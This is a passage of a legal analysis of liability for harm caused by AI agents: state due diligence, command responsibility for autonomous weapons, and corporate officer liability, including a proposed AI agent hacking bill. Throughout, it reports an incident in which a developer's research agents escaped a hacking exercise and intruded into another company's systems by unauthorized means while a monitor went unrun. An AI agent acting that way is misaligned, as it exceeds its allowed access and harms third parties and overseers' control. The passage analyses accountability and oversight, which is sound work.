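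Druzin and colleagues avoid much of this dispute by relying on the right to life. The UN Human Rights Committee interprets that right as requiring states to act on reasonably foreseeable threats, and it has considered a danger from rising seas that was 10 to 15 years away. The threat does not have to come from a human being, so it could come from an AI system that nobody controls. But claimants abroad may fall outside the state's jurisdiction. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has said that states can be responsible for environmental damage to people outside their territory, while the European Court of Human Rights refused in 2024 to hear Portuguese applicants' climate claims against 32 other countries because the applicants were outside those countries' jurisdiction.

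### Licensing, testing and incident notification

Even if the duty applies to frontier AI, the law does not prescribe particular measures, but earlier cases suggest what a court would look for.

The European Court of Human Rights requires states to regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities. It held Turkey responsible for deaths in a methane explosion at a garbage dump near Istanbul, about two years after an expert report had warned officials of the danger. Druzin and colleagues propose allowing AI products onto the market only once their potential effects, including any existential threat, are fully understood. They concede that shifting the burden of proof to developers lacks sufficient international support, and the International Court of Justice declined in *Pulp Mills* to read the precautionary approach as shifting that burden. A state could therefore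 probably choose another equally effective system. A license required only for public release would not have prevented the July intrusion, because it came mostly from an unreleased research model.

Testing rules would have to cover what companies do internally. The nearest precedent is *Pulp Mills*, under which a state must require an impact assessment before a risky project begins. For an AI company, this could mean assessing the risk of escape before giving agents a hacking exercise. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the testing group Apollo Research, went further at the Senate hearing that Roll Call covered, recommending mandatory evaluations during development and internal use. He also said that companies should preserve the models' written reasoning.

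After July, a wealthy state would find it hard to justify having no such rules. Under the climate opinion, states should use readily available technology, such as the monitor that OpenAI had but did not run on its July test. States may also consider cost, and critics of AI regulation say that precaution would slow innovation. At the hearing, Republican senators said that the United States must not fall behind China. Those arguments are stronger against halting development than against monitoring internal tests.

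Incident notification has two stages. The developer tells its government, which then warns any state that may be in danger, as Albania should have warned the British ships. If the law had required OpenAI to report the warning sign that one of its teams saw in May, the government would have had a chance to intervene before the July attack, and it could not have argued later that it did not know.

### The White House accord

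The US government could point to the accord it reached with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. The companies committed to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the accord's message as "police yourselves". The accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

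On 3 December, the White House added that the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

A voluntary program can count toward due diligence, because states may choose their own means. Outside audits would also give the government information it would otherwise lack. But the accord does not satisfy the requirement in *Pulp Mills* that a state enforce its rules and supervise private operators. A company that dismissed its auditor and kept testing would break its promise without breaking any law. Senator Andy Kim similarly said at the hearing that the country could not rely only on voluntary commitments, which might be "empty declarations".

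A court would have to consider all American law, including the law of individual states. California enacted a law in 2025 that requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, and its attorney general is suing OpenAI. Negligence claims may also make companies more careful. But most of these measures take effect after something has gone wrong, and many depend on which state the developer is in. The accord and existing law together would therefore probably not be enough if an AI agent caused serious damage abroad that the July incidents had made foreseeable.

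Binding standards with penalties would change that assessment. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal have proposed a Department of Energy program to test advanced AI for risks including loss of control.

### Reparation

A state that has breached its duty must end any continuing breach and may have to guarantee that it will not happen again. Boutin considers these obligations one of the features that make state responsibility useful for AI. For a home government, they would mean regulating the developer properly. The state must also make full reparation under Article 31 of the Articles on State Responsibility.

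Article 34 lists three forms of reparation, which a court can combine. Restitution, under Article 35, restores the earlier situation, for instance by returning stolen data and deleting the copies. The responsible state does not owe restitution if it is materially impossible or if the burden would far outweigh the benefit. Compensation, under Article 36, covers financial loss, including lost profits that the injured state can prove, but does not include punitive damages. Satisfaction, under Article 37, addresses injury that the other two forms cannot make good, usually through an acknowledgment of the breach or an apology.

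A state can be responsible without having caused damage, but to obtain compensation the injured state must prove that the breach caused its loss. The climate opinion repeats the usual test, "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury. This test is hard to meet when the wrongful act is an omission. In *Bosnia Genocide*, the court awarded no compensation for Serbia's failure to try to prevent the Srebrenica massacre, because Bosnia had not proved that proper efforts would have averted it. A state harmed by an AI agent would have to show that the missing regulation would have stopped the agent. Evidence like OpenAI's later run of its monitor would help a great deal, but it is available only because the company chose to produce and publish it.

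Even a successful claimant may recover little. In 2005 the International Court of Justice held Uganda responsible for invading the Democratic Republic of the Congo and for failing to prevent abuses by others in the district it occupied. The DRC claimed more than $11 billion. In 2022, 23 years after the case began, the court awarded $325 million, about 3 percent of the claim. Of this, $225 million was for harm to people, $40 million for property and $60 million for natural resources. The court rejected the largest item, damage to the Congolese economy as a whole, because the DRC had not shown a sufficiently direct link to Uganda's conduct. For much of the rest, the evidence was too poor for precise figures, so the court awarded overall sums.

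States sometimes recover more of what they claim. Britain claimed £875,000 in *Corfu Channel* and was awarded £843,947, because damage to ships is fairly easy to price, although Albania did not settle the debt until the 1990s. An AI intrusion may fall between the two cases. Computer logs can show exactly which machines an agent entered, but the wider losses from a failed bank or power grid would be as hard to prove as the DRC's. A state might also be unable to recover the cost of investigating the intrusion. In the *Trail Smelter Arbitration*, the tribunal refused to count what the US government had spent on investigating the fumes as damage under the 1935 treaty.

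The home state would owe this money to the injured state, not to the hospital or company that suffered the loss. The developer would pay nothing unless its government passed on the cost. Liability would therefore affect the developer's behavior only indirectly, if its government regulated it more strictly to avoid paying.

### Consent to jurisdiction and countermeasures

An international court can hear a case between states only if both have consented. The *Trail Smelter* and *Corfu Channel* cases each rested on a special agreement, but Albania still argued late in *Corfu Channel* that it had not agreed to let the court set the amount of compensation. States can also consent through a treaty clause or a general declaration. The United States withdrew its general declaration in 1985, during the *Nicaragua* case, and China has none. A state harmed by an American or Chinese developer would thus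 need a treaty that happened to cover the dispute. The General Assembly could instead request an advisory opinion on AI, as it did on climate change. An advisory opinion would not require any state's consent, but it would not award damages.

Without a court to hear its claim, the injured state can take countermeasures. These are normally unlawful acts, such as suspending a treaty obligation, that the law permits to make the responsible state comply. The injured state must usually first call on the other state to comply and offer to negotiate. Its countermeasures must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and they may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights. In the hospital example, France might suspend part of an aviation agreement with the United States. Disabling the developer's servers would be riskier. If the US government turned out to have exercised due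 diligence, there would have been no breach, and France itself would have acted unlawfully.

Small states may also hesitate to take countermeasures against a country they depend on for trade or defense. A simpler response would be to bar the developer's products from their markets. Unless a trade agreement prohibits it, a government can do this without proving that the developer's home state did anything wrong.

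## Command responsibility and whether an AI system can be a subordinate

State responsibility may require a government that fails to restrain its AI companies to make reparation to another state, but it does not make officials criminally liable. Command responsibility, also called superior responsibility, can make individual commanders and civilian superiors criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes. It applies when a superior had effective control over the subordinates, knew or was culpably ignorant of their crimes, and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish those crimes.

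Command responsibility covers only international crimes, so it would not apply to the Hugging Face intrusion. The closest AI case is an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human intervention.

### From Yamashita to the Rome Statute

General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded the Japanese forces in the Philippines in the last year of the Second World War. American prosecutors charged him with permitting his troops to commit atrocities. They listed 123 acts, one of which involved the killing or mistreatment of more than 25,000 civilians, but did not allege in the charge that he had ordered any of them. A military commission sentenced him to death, and the US Supreme Court let the conviction stand in 1946. The majority held that a commander must take the measures within his power to protect prisoners and civilians from his troops, in an opinion that the International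 Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reprints in *United States, In re Yamashita*.

Justice Frank Murphy wrote in dissent that American forces had deliberately wrecked Yamashita's communications and were now condemning him for losing control. Justice Wiley Rutledge objected in his own dissent (reproduced on the history site PHDN) that the majority never said whether a commander had to know of the crimes.

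Later law partly addressed both objections. In *Bagosora* (2011), the appeals chamber of the Rwanda tribunal held that a crisis does not free a superior from the duty, but that the measures required depend on how much control the superior had (extract at Case Matrix Network, an online legal library). On knowledge, Article 86 of Additional Protocol I (1977) provides that superiors can be responsible if they knew, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude, that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach. They must then take all feasible measures within their power. Article 87 requires commanders to prevent grave breaches and, where necessary, to suppress and report them, according to ICRC's *Command responsibility and failure to act*.

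The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) worked out what control means in a case about Čelebići, a prison camp where Bosnian Muslims and Croats abused Bosnian Serb detainees. In *Prosecutor v. Delalic* (1998), it convicted the camp's de facto commander but acquitted Zejnil Delalić because he was not the superior of those who committed the crimes. The ICTY's *Appeal Judgement in the Celebici case* (2001) affirmed his acquittal. The test is whether the superior had the "material ability" to prevent or punish the crimes, so influence alone is not enough. Dario Kordić, a powerful Bosnian Croat politician, sometimes gave orders to troops, but the ICTY did not consider him their superior because he lacked that ability, as extracts at Case Matrix Network show.

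The Čelebići appeal judges also read the knowledge test narrowly. Under the ICTY's statute, a superior must have known or "had reason to know" of the crimes. IRMCT's *Had reason to know standard*, a digest of the UN tribunals' case law, explains that general information is enough if it put the superior on notice. But a superior who had no such information is not liable merely for failing to look for it.

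Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), is stricter with military commanders than with civilian superiors. Commanders are liable if they knew or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" of the crimes. ICC judges have read this as a duty to find out what the troops are doing, so a general who never asked for reports can be guilty. A civilian superior is liable only if the crimes concerned activities within their responsibility and control and they knew or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" the crimes, so a minister who never received reports would not be guilty.

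### Why Bemba's conviction failed

In 2002, Jean-Pierre Bemba sent the Congolese militia he led into the Central African Republic to help its president. His soldiers murdered, raped and looted. The ICC convicted him as their commander in March 2016 and later sentenced him to 18 years in prison. He had ordered an inquiry and put a few soldiers on trial, but the trial judges considered his efforts grossly inadequate.

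In June 2018 the appeals chamber acquitted him by three judges to two. The majority held that the trial judges had not properly considered how hard it was for him to investigate crimes in a foreign country from a distance. A commander does not have to take every conceivable measure and may weigh costs and benefits. Prosecutors therefore have to identify a serious shortcoming that the commander knew about and could have corrected, not just list other things the commander might have done. The two dissenting judges would have upheld the conviction.

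This reasoning would help a commander accused over an autonomous weapon. After any accident, an expert can think of another test that might have exposed the fault. Under *Bemba*, the failure to run that test would not be enough to convict a commander who had ordered reasonable tests and acted on the results.

### Whether the superior shares the subordinate's crime

Lawyers disagree about what a convicted superior is guilty of. On one view, the superior is guilty of the subordinate's crime, as an accomplice would be. Article 28 supports this view by making commanders responsible "for crimes" their forces commit. On the other view, the superior is guilty of a separate offense, a failure of duty. In *Halilović* (2005), ICTY judges said that a commander is responsible "not as though he had committed the crime himself", and that the seriousness of the subordinates' crimes only helps determine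 how serious the failure was.

The first view can produce odd results. A court could convict a commander of genocide, a crime that requires intent, merely because he should have known about it. Article 28 also says that the crimes must be "a result of" the failure to exercise proper control, but failing to punish soldiers cannot cause crimes they have already committed. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, prefer the second view for reasons like these. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, notes that most judges and scholars hold the first.

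The dispute matters for AI because a superior can share in a crime only if someone else has committed one. If the superior's offense is instead a failure of duty, a machine's harmful act might be enough to trigger it. But *Halilović* also concerned crimes by human subordinates, so adopting the failure-of-duty view would not by itself settle whether a machine can be a subordinate.

### Testing the analogy element by element

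The doctrine applies as usual if a soldier deliberately uses an AI system to kill civilians and the commander does nothing, because the soldier is the subordinate. The dispute concerns attacks that no human intended. Buchan and Tsagourias propose extending the doctrine to these attacks by analogy, treating the autonomous weapon itself as the subordinate. They wrote about cyber weapons, but most of their reasoning also applies to drones.

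One argument for treating an AI weapon as a subordinate is that a commander can give it orders, limit where and when it operates, monitor it and withdraw it. These powers resemble several signs of effective control that the *Bemba* trial judges listed. Soldiers also make their own decisions, yet they remain subordinates because they work within a system of command. Spadaro replies that commanders can limit and withdraw any weapon, including a missile, which nobody calls a subordinate. Other items on the judges' list, such as the power to promote and discipline, make sense only for people.

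Even if Spadaro is wrong about this, the analogy fails for the weapons that are hardest to supervise. Buchan and Tsagourias accept that a commander may lack effective control over a weapon that acts too fast to stop or works inside a closed network. Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site, could not communicate with its operators once it was inside the site's closed network. They also say that the doctrine covers a weapon that carries out an order in an unexpected way, but not a "rogue" weapon that pursues a goal outside its command. That line would be hard to draw for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they pursued their assigned goal by means that nobody had authorized.

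A commander could therefore reduce the risk of prosecution by choosing a weapon that nobody can supervise. Buchan and Tsagourias answer that a reasonable commander would not deploy a weapon without being able to control it or predict its behavior. But that argument concerns what the commander should have known, which a court would consider only after finding that the commander had effective control.

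The knowledge element is easier to apply to AI systems, since software can leave better records than soldiers do. According to Buchan and Tsagourias, commanders cannot use their failure to understand the technology as an excuse. They must learn a weapon's limits, check its reports and install available safety upgrades. If a weapon reports a civilian target before attacking, its commander has knowledge of the coming attack, unless the report arrives too late or among too much data to be useful. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, considers it unclear how far the "should have known" standard would require a superior to foresee new behavior by a system that learns.

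If a court did treat a weapon as a subordinate, the result could depend on which knowledge test applied:

| Test | A report of the weapon's errors reached the superior, who did not read it | Nobody tested the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I and the ICTY | Probably met, because the information was available | Probably not met |
| Rome Statute, military commander | Probably met | Possibly met, if a reasonable commander would have ordered tests |
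| Rome Statute, civilian superior | Met only if the superior deliberately ignored clear information | Not met |

The duty to prevent crimes also transfers well. A commander can have a weapon tested, program it to recognize protected sites and switch it off if it goes wrong. The duty to punish is harder to transfer because, as Spadaro points out, a commander cannot discipline a weapon or refer it to a prosecutor, and the threat of punishment does not deter it. She concludes that the commander lacks the "material ability" on which effective control depends. This goes too far, because the ICC defines effective control as the ability to prevent *or* repress crimes *or* refer them to the authorities, and a commander who can switch the weapon off can prevent them. Buchan and Tsagourias add that Article 28 refers to repressing crimes, which the *Bemba* trial judges took to include restraining them.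 Repairing a faulty weapon or taking it out of service could count as repression.

The last and most serious obstacle is that command responsibility requires a crime, and a crime normally requires a guilty mind. Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that a weapon's processing could amount to awareness, but they rely mainly on the argument that a prohibited act is enough. They note that if a mentally ill soldier kills civilians, the soldier may be excused while the commander who failed to stop the killing remains liable. Spadaro answers that such excuses are exceptional, whereas a machine can never form the required intent. Coco agrees that AI systems cannot commit crimes at present. Spadaro and Coco read the existing law better. A criminal court should hesitate to extend that law, because the Rome Statute requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and resolve ambiguity in favor of the accused.

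### Proposals to change the law

In 2017, Peter Margulies, a law professor at Roger Williams University, proposed adapting command responsibility by imposing a duty of continuing supervision, which he called "dynamic diligence". Commanders would have to review a weapon's performance regularly, adjust how people and the machine share control, and limit where and how long it operates. A commander who neglected this duty could be liable for the weapon's unlawful attacks.

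Spadaro objects that holding superiors liable for machine errors in this way would punish negligence and widen the gap between what superiors did and what they are convicted of. Close supervision of a large drone swarm may also be impossible, because its operator can change how individual drones react but cannot direct the swarm as a whole. But Spadaro derives similar duties from existing law for commanders whose human subordinates operate such weapons. These commanders should obtain reports on attacks, have the weapon reprogrammed when necessary, and ensure that operators are trained to recognize malfunctions. She and Margulies therefore disagree more about when carelessness is a crime than about what a careful commander does.

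New offenses would avoid the fiction that the machine is a subordinate. In 2016, Neha Jain, a scholar of international criminal law, explored new forms of individual responsibility for autonomous weapons. An offense of recklessly or negligently deploying such a weapon would not depend on a crime by anyone else, and it could carry a lower sentence than murder or genocide. However, states would have to agree on it, and it could not apply to earlier conduct. Coco notes that international criminal law has deliberately kept its threshold above negligence, though he thinks lowering it could ensure accountability for people who deploy AI without enough caution. Of the proposals for punishing individuals, a new offense most accurately describes what the commander did wrong.

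Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, would hold the state liable instead. Under her 2016 proposal for "war torts", a state would pay for serious violations of the laws of war by its autonomous weapons, even if no individual had acted willfully. Crootof argues that it would be unjust to convict commanders for acts of a weapon that they can "neither predict nor punish". But because the state would pay, an individual commander might have little reason to be more careful. Boutin replies to supporters of state responsibility that it operates alongside individual responsibility, so states do not have to choose between them. Crootof's objection to convicting commanders also depends on the attack having been unpredictable, which is not always true.

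### A commander who knew the error rate

Suppose an army tests a drone that finds and attacks military vehicles, and 3 percent of the vehicles it selects are civilian. A general reads the test results and approves the drone for use in a city without requiring a person to confirm each target. The drone attacks 200 vehicles, one of which is a school bus full of children.

If soldiers launch an AI-controlled drone and it hits civilians, their general is probably not liable under the existing law of command responsibility. The drone committed no crime, and the soldiers followed an approved procedure and did not intend to hit civilians. If a court accepted the analogy between the drone and a human subordinate, the case would depend on whether the general had taken reasonable measures, such as keeping the drone away from school routes.

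Prosecutors would do better to charge the general directly. Coco considers a similar example, in which a general ignores earlier misidentifications and an autonomous weapon destroys a school. Coco finds that the general could be guilty as a perpetrator if the applicable law accepts recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. The ICTY accepted recklessness for the crime of attacking civilians, and the ICRC's commentary on Additional Protocol I also accepts it.

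The ICC's general rule is stricter. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the general must have meant to attack civilians or been aware that this would happen "in the ordinary course of events", which the court reads as virtual certainty. Whether the general was certain depends on whether the court considers a single attack or the whole campaign. If the drone's errors are independent of one another, the probability of at least one civilian target in *n* attacks is 1 − 0.97*ⁿ*. That is 3 percent for one attack but 99.8 percent for 200, with six wrong targets expected on average. A prosecutor would point to the whole campaign. The defense would reply that every air force knows some of its pilots will misidentify targets, and that this does not mean it directs attacks at civilians. The defense has the stronger argument because the crime is defined as "intentionally directing attacks" against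 civilians.

Where recklessness is enough, the court would still have to decide whether the risk was justified. Using the drone might have been the more careful choice if human crews in the same city would have chosen wrongly 5 percent of the time. The general would be much harder to defend if a person could have caught most of the drone's errors in twenty seconds. The setting of the tests also matters, because an error rate measured in open desert is weak evidence of the rate in a crowded city. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* argues that a system is reliable only for a given task and user.

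Domestic criminal law shows that a conviction does not require treating the drone as a subordinate. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* recounts the Californian case of Marjorie Knoller, whose dog killed a neighbor. Her two dogs had previously threatened people or other dogs, or been out of control, about 30 times. A jury convicted her of murder, although the dog had committed no crime. The state's supreme court held that such a charge required her to have been aware that she was endangering someone's life. The general's report is a comparable warning, although armies may lawfully take risks in war that dog owners may not take in an apartment building.

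The general would be more likely to be liable after the bus was hit. Spadaro argues that a first malfunction puts both operators and superiors on notice, and that a superior may then have to withdraw the weapon until it is fixed. Operators who kept using it could now have the mental state the crime requires, and the general would be liable as their commander for letting them continue. If approving the drone was itself a reckless war crime, an army chief who had read the report and let the approval stand could also be liable under ordinary command responsibility, with the general as the subordinate.

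## Personal liability of company leaders for failing to prevent AI harm

Command responsibility does not work for AI systems, mainly because it requires a crime by a subordinate, and an AI agent cannot commit one. Several rules for companies similarly depend on a leader's knowledge, power to control and failure to act. Some apply even if no subordinate had a guilty mind, so a legislature could adapt them to cover an executive who let an unsafe test go ahead.

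### Responsible corporate officers

The US responsible corporate officer doctrine is harsher than command responsibility in one respect, because prosecutors do not have to prove that the officer knew anything. The doctrine began with *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Joseph Dotterweich ran a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and sold them under its own label, and some of its shipments were mislabeled or adulterated. A jury convicted him but could not agree about the company. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four, reading the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act as placing the risk on a person "otherwise innocent but standing in responsible relation to a public danger".

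*United States v. Park* (1975) extended this liability to John Park, the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse in 1971, the Food and Drug Administration wrote to Park, and inspectors found signs of rodents again in 1972. Park said he had left sanitation to dependable subordinates, but he had received a similar warning about a Philadelphia warehouse in 1970, so he had reason to doubt that the arrangement worked. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction and $250 fine. Prosecutors must show that the officer's position carried the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that the officer did not do so. An officer who was powerless to prevent the violation has a defense.

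Penalties for company leaders can include prison. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for Jack and Peter DeCoster, who ran an egg company whose eggs had caused a salmonella outbreak. Prosecutors had not identified anyone at the company who knew that the eggs were contaminated.

The responsible corporate officer doctrine avoids the question of whether an AI can have a guilty mind, because the underlying offense does not require anyone to have one. For example, a company can commit an offense by storing food in a rat-infested warehouse, whatever its staff intended. Congress could similarly make it an offense for a company to let its AI agents enter other people's computers without permission. An executive with the authority to order better containment would then be liable, without a court having to find intent in the agent or the engineers who started it.

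But the doctrine currently applies only under particular statutes, mainly on food, drugs, medical devices and pollution. It already covers a company that sells an AI system as a medical device, but not a laboratory that tests hacking agents. By contrast, under the main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized, as *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the current CFAA for hacks like the one on Hugging Face.

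### Oversight duties in Delaware

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware law lets shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. The duty of oversight comes from *In re Caremark* (1996), which concerned a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. The court said directors must try in good faith to set up a system for learning whether the company is obeying the law.

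Since *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a claimant has had to prove either that the directors made no attempt to set up a monitoring system, or that they had one and consciously ignored the information it produced. In both cases, the directors must have acted in bad faith, knowing that they were not doing their job. Carelessness is not enough, and an honest attempt that failed is a defense. For many years courts dismissed nearly all of these claims.

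*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made such suits somewhat easier to bring. Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its managers had repeatedly received bad test results, but the board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for discussing it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. Keeping AI agents contained is arguably just as central to a company that builds them.

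In January 2023, the court in *McDonald's* confirmed that officers, like directors, have oversight duties. These duties are usually limited to the officer's own area, and officers must report serious warning signs upward. The claim was against the company's head of human resources, who had allegedly ignored widespread sexual harassment. Two months later, the court dismissed the claims against the directors, who had responded to the warnings.

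On the published facts, OpenAI's leaders would probably win a case of this kind over the events of July. The people who handled the outage earlier that month did not understand what they were seeing, which may have been careless but was not bad faith. That defense would be weaker after another escape. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer interviewed by Johnson, argues that only the first company to have such an incident could say it did not know its agents could behave that way. A board that had still not asked for regular reports on escapes would closely resemble Blue Bell's.

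Even a successful claim would do little for outsiders, because damages go to the company rather than to the hospital or business that its AI agents attacked. Directors' insurance often pays any settlement. *Caremark* also mainly concerns failures to oversee compliance with the law, so directors' liability is uncertain if it is unclear whether an agent's intrusion broke any law.

### From failing to prevent fraud to failing to prevent AI harm

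British law has a more direct way to punish a company for poor precautions. Since September 2025, a large organization has been guilty of an offense if an employee, agent or other associated person commits fraud intending to benefit it. An organization is large if it meets at least two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover and more than £18 million in assets. Prosecutors need not show that any manager knew of the fraud. The organization has a defense if it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud or could not reasonably have been expected to have any. The fine is unlimited, but the offense does not make directors personally liable.

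It also does not cover an AI agent that deceives customers on its own initiative, because the agent cannot commit fraud. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) proposes a new offense that keeps the British structure without requiring a crime by someone else. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a statutory threshold, and that the company had developed and deployed the system. Internal use would count as deployment. The company would escape conviction if it proved it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

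If the harm in July had been above the threshold, OpenAI would have had to explain to a court why its monitor was not running. Slabe wants this kind of public trial of the company's safeguards, in which the company has to produce the evidence because it is the one that holds it. A prosecution also does not depend on the victim's willingness to sue. Hugging Face chose to work with OpenAI instead of suing, which Slabe considers rational for a smaller company that depends on others in its industry.

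A simpler reform would be to treat the AI system's conduct as the company's own. US federal law already attributes employees' crimes to a company if they act within the scope of their job and at least partly for its benefit. The law professor Mihailis Diamantis proposes extending this to AI that a company controls and benefits from. Slabe rejects this for three reasons:

- Attribution ignores the company's precautions, so a careful laboratory would be as guilty as a reckless one.
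- Most crimes require a state of mind, which an AI system does not have. Diamantis would infer one from a pattern of harmful conduct, but such a pattern could be difficult and expensive to prove.
- Prosecutors would have to fit the system's behavior to the definition of an existing crime, whereas under the new offense they would only have to prove the harm and its link to the company.

The point about precautions is somewhat overstated. US prosecutors consider a company's compliance program when deciding whether to charge it, and the federal sentencing guidelines can reduce its fine if the program was effective, but having a program does not make the company innocent. The argument about fitting conduct to a crime is stronger, and it also reveals a problem with Slabe's own proposal. If the harm does not have to result from anything otherwise criminal, only the threshold separates a crime from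 an ordinary accident, and Slabe does not say where it should be.

The proposal would also fail to cover a bank that ran a purchased model without any safeguards, because a defendant must have both developed and deployed the system.

Slabe accepts strict liability for civil damages and for minor regulatory breaches such as missed reporting deadlines, but not for this offense. Convicting a company that could prove it had done everything right would weaken the public condemnation that a conviction expresses, and might deter useful work. These are good reasons to allow that proof as a defense. However, the offense would apply only to the company, not to the executives who chose its precautions.

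### The Hawley-Murphy bill

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) to make operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

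The mental state the bill requires of operators depends on what the word "knowingly" applies to. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) describes an operator as liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss. A Taiwanese report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), describes an operator who knows that the agent will recklessly cause it. The second version would be much harder to prove, because almost every operator knows that its agent is running, but very few know in advance that it will cause damage or loss.

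Both summaries also attribute recklessness to the agent, which is odd because a court that doubts whether software can intend anything will also doubt whether it can be reckless. The provision would work better if it required the operator to be reckless. Roll Call reported that Hawley described it this way, saying that users would be liable for reckless deployment.

Developers would be liable if they failed to implement reasonable safeguards against hacking when they knew, or had reason to know, that their agent was capable of it. Hawley called this liability for "reckless design", but the test is closer to negligence, because a developer could fail it without being aware of any danger. The difference could affect verdicts. Just Security recounts that an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide after a fire in one of its Pintos killed three people, even though prosecutors argued that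 its executives had known about the fuel tank's design flaw. The jury might have decided differently if it had been asked only whether Ford had used reasonable safeguards.

| Element | Command responsibility | Operator under the bill | Developer under the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to control | Effective control over the people who committed the crimes | Running the agent | Having developed the agent, possibly even if someone else now runs it |
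| Knowledge | Knew of the crimes or, for military commanders at the ICC, should have known | Knew that the agent was running or, on the stricter reading, that it would cause damage | Knew or had reason to know that the agent was capable of hacking |
| Failure to act | Did not take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish the crimes | Recklessness, with no stated list of measures | Did not implement reasonable safeguards |

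The largest difference is in what a developer must know to be liable. A commander's knowledge has to concern particular crimes or a real risk of them. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realize it was responsible for the breach of Hugging Face. Its leaders could use that delay as a defense under a rule modeled on command responsibility, but not under the bill, because the bill's knowledge requirement only concerns what the developer's agent can do. OpenAI was running the July test to measure that. Every leading developer tests its models for hacking ability, so the knowledge requirement would rarely protect one, and most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable.

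The bill could also make developers liable for models they don't control. The developer of a freely downloadable model would lack the "material ability" that command responsibility requires, but could still be liable for releasing the model without safeguards. If users can easily remove the safeguards, a court would have to decide whether those safeguards were ever reasonable. But the summaries of the bill mention no counterpart to a commander's duty to punish or report crimes afterward, so liability for containing an intrusion badly or concealing it would have to come from another rule.

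The CFAA already allows up to five years in prison for recklessly causing serious damage and up to ten for causing damage intentionally. Murphy has said that executives could go to jail, but operators and developers are usually companies. If the bill relies on existing law, prosecutors would need a further rule to hold the people in charge liable. They could charge an executive as an accomplice, but Just Security notes that this requires an intention to help the crime succeed. Officers of Backpage, a classified-ads website, were convicted after prosecutors showed that the company had edited advertisements to disguise prostitution. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face. To make Murphy's warning credible, Congress would have to add a clause that holds responsible officers liable, like the one the Supreme Court read into the food and drug law.

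### The case for punishing individuals

The main argument for such a clause is that executives cannot pass a prison sentence on to their company or an insurer. By contrast, a company can often pay its executives' legal costs and civil damages, or buy insurance for them. A company can also absorb its own fine as a cost of business, and its shareholders bear the loss, including those who had no say. The ordinary maximum fine for an organization convicted of a federal felony is $500,000, or twice the gain or loss if that is greater. When the measurable loss is small, this is trivial for a frontier developer.

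Personal liability also addresses the delay between an executive's reward and the harm. An executive may collect a bonus this year for releasing a model and leave before it does serious harm. Damages against the company would then fall on other people, but a prosecutor can still charge the executive who approved the release.

Critics reply that leaders would protect themselves by not finding out. It is hard to prove that a chief executive knew about dangerous behavior if they never received a report on it, and a company might stop keeping its models' written reasoning. US law partly addresses this with the doctrine of willful blindness, which treats defendants as knowing a fact if they believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. The doctrine does not cover an executive who never thought to ask. The bill's "reason to know" test does, and *Park* goes further by not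 requiring knowledge at all. The risk of deliberate ignorance is therefore more an argument against requiring actual knowledge than against personal liability in general.

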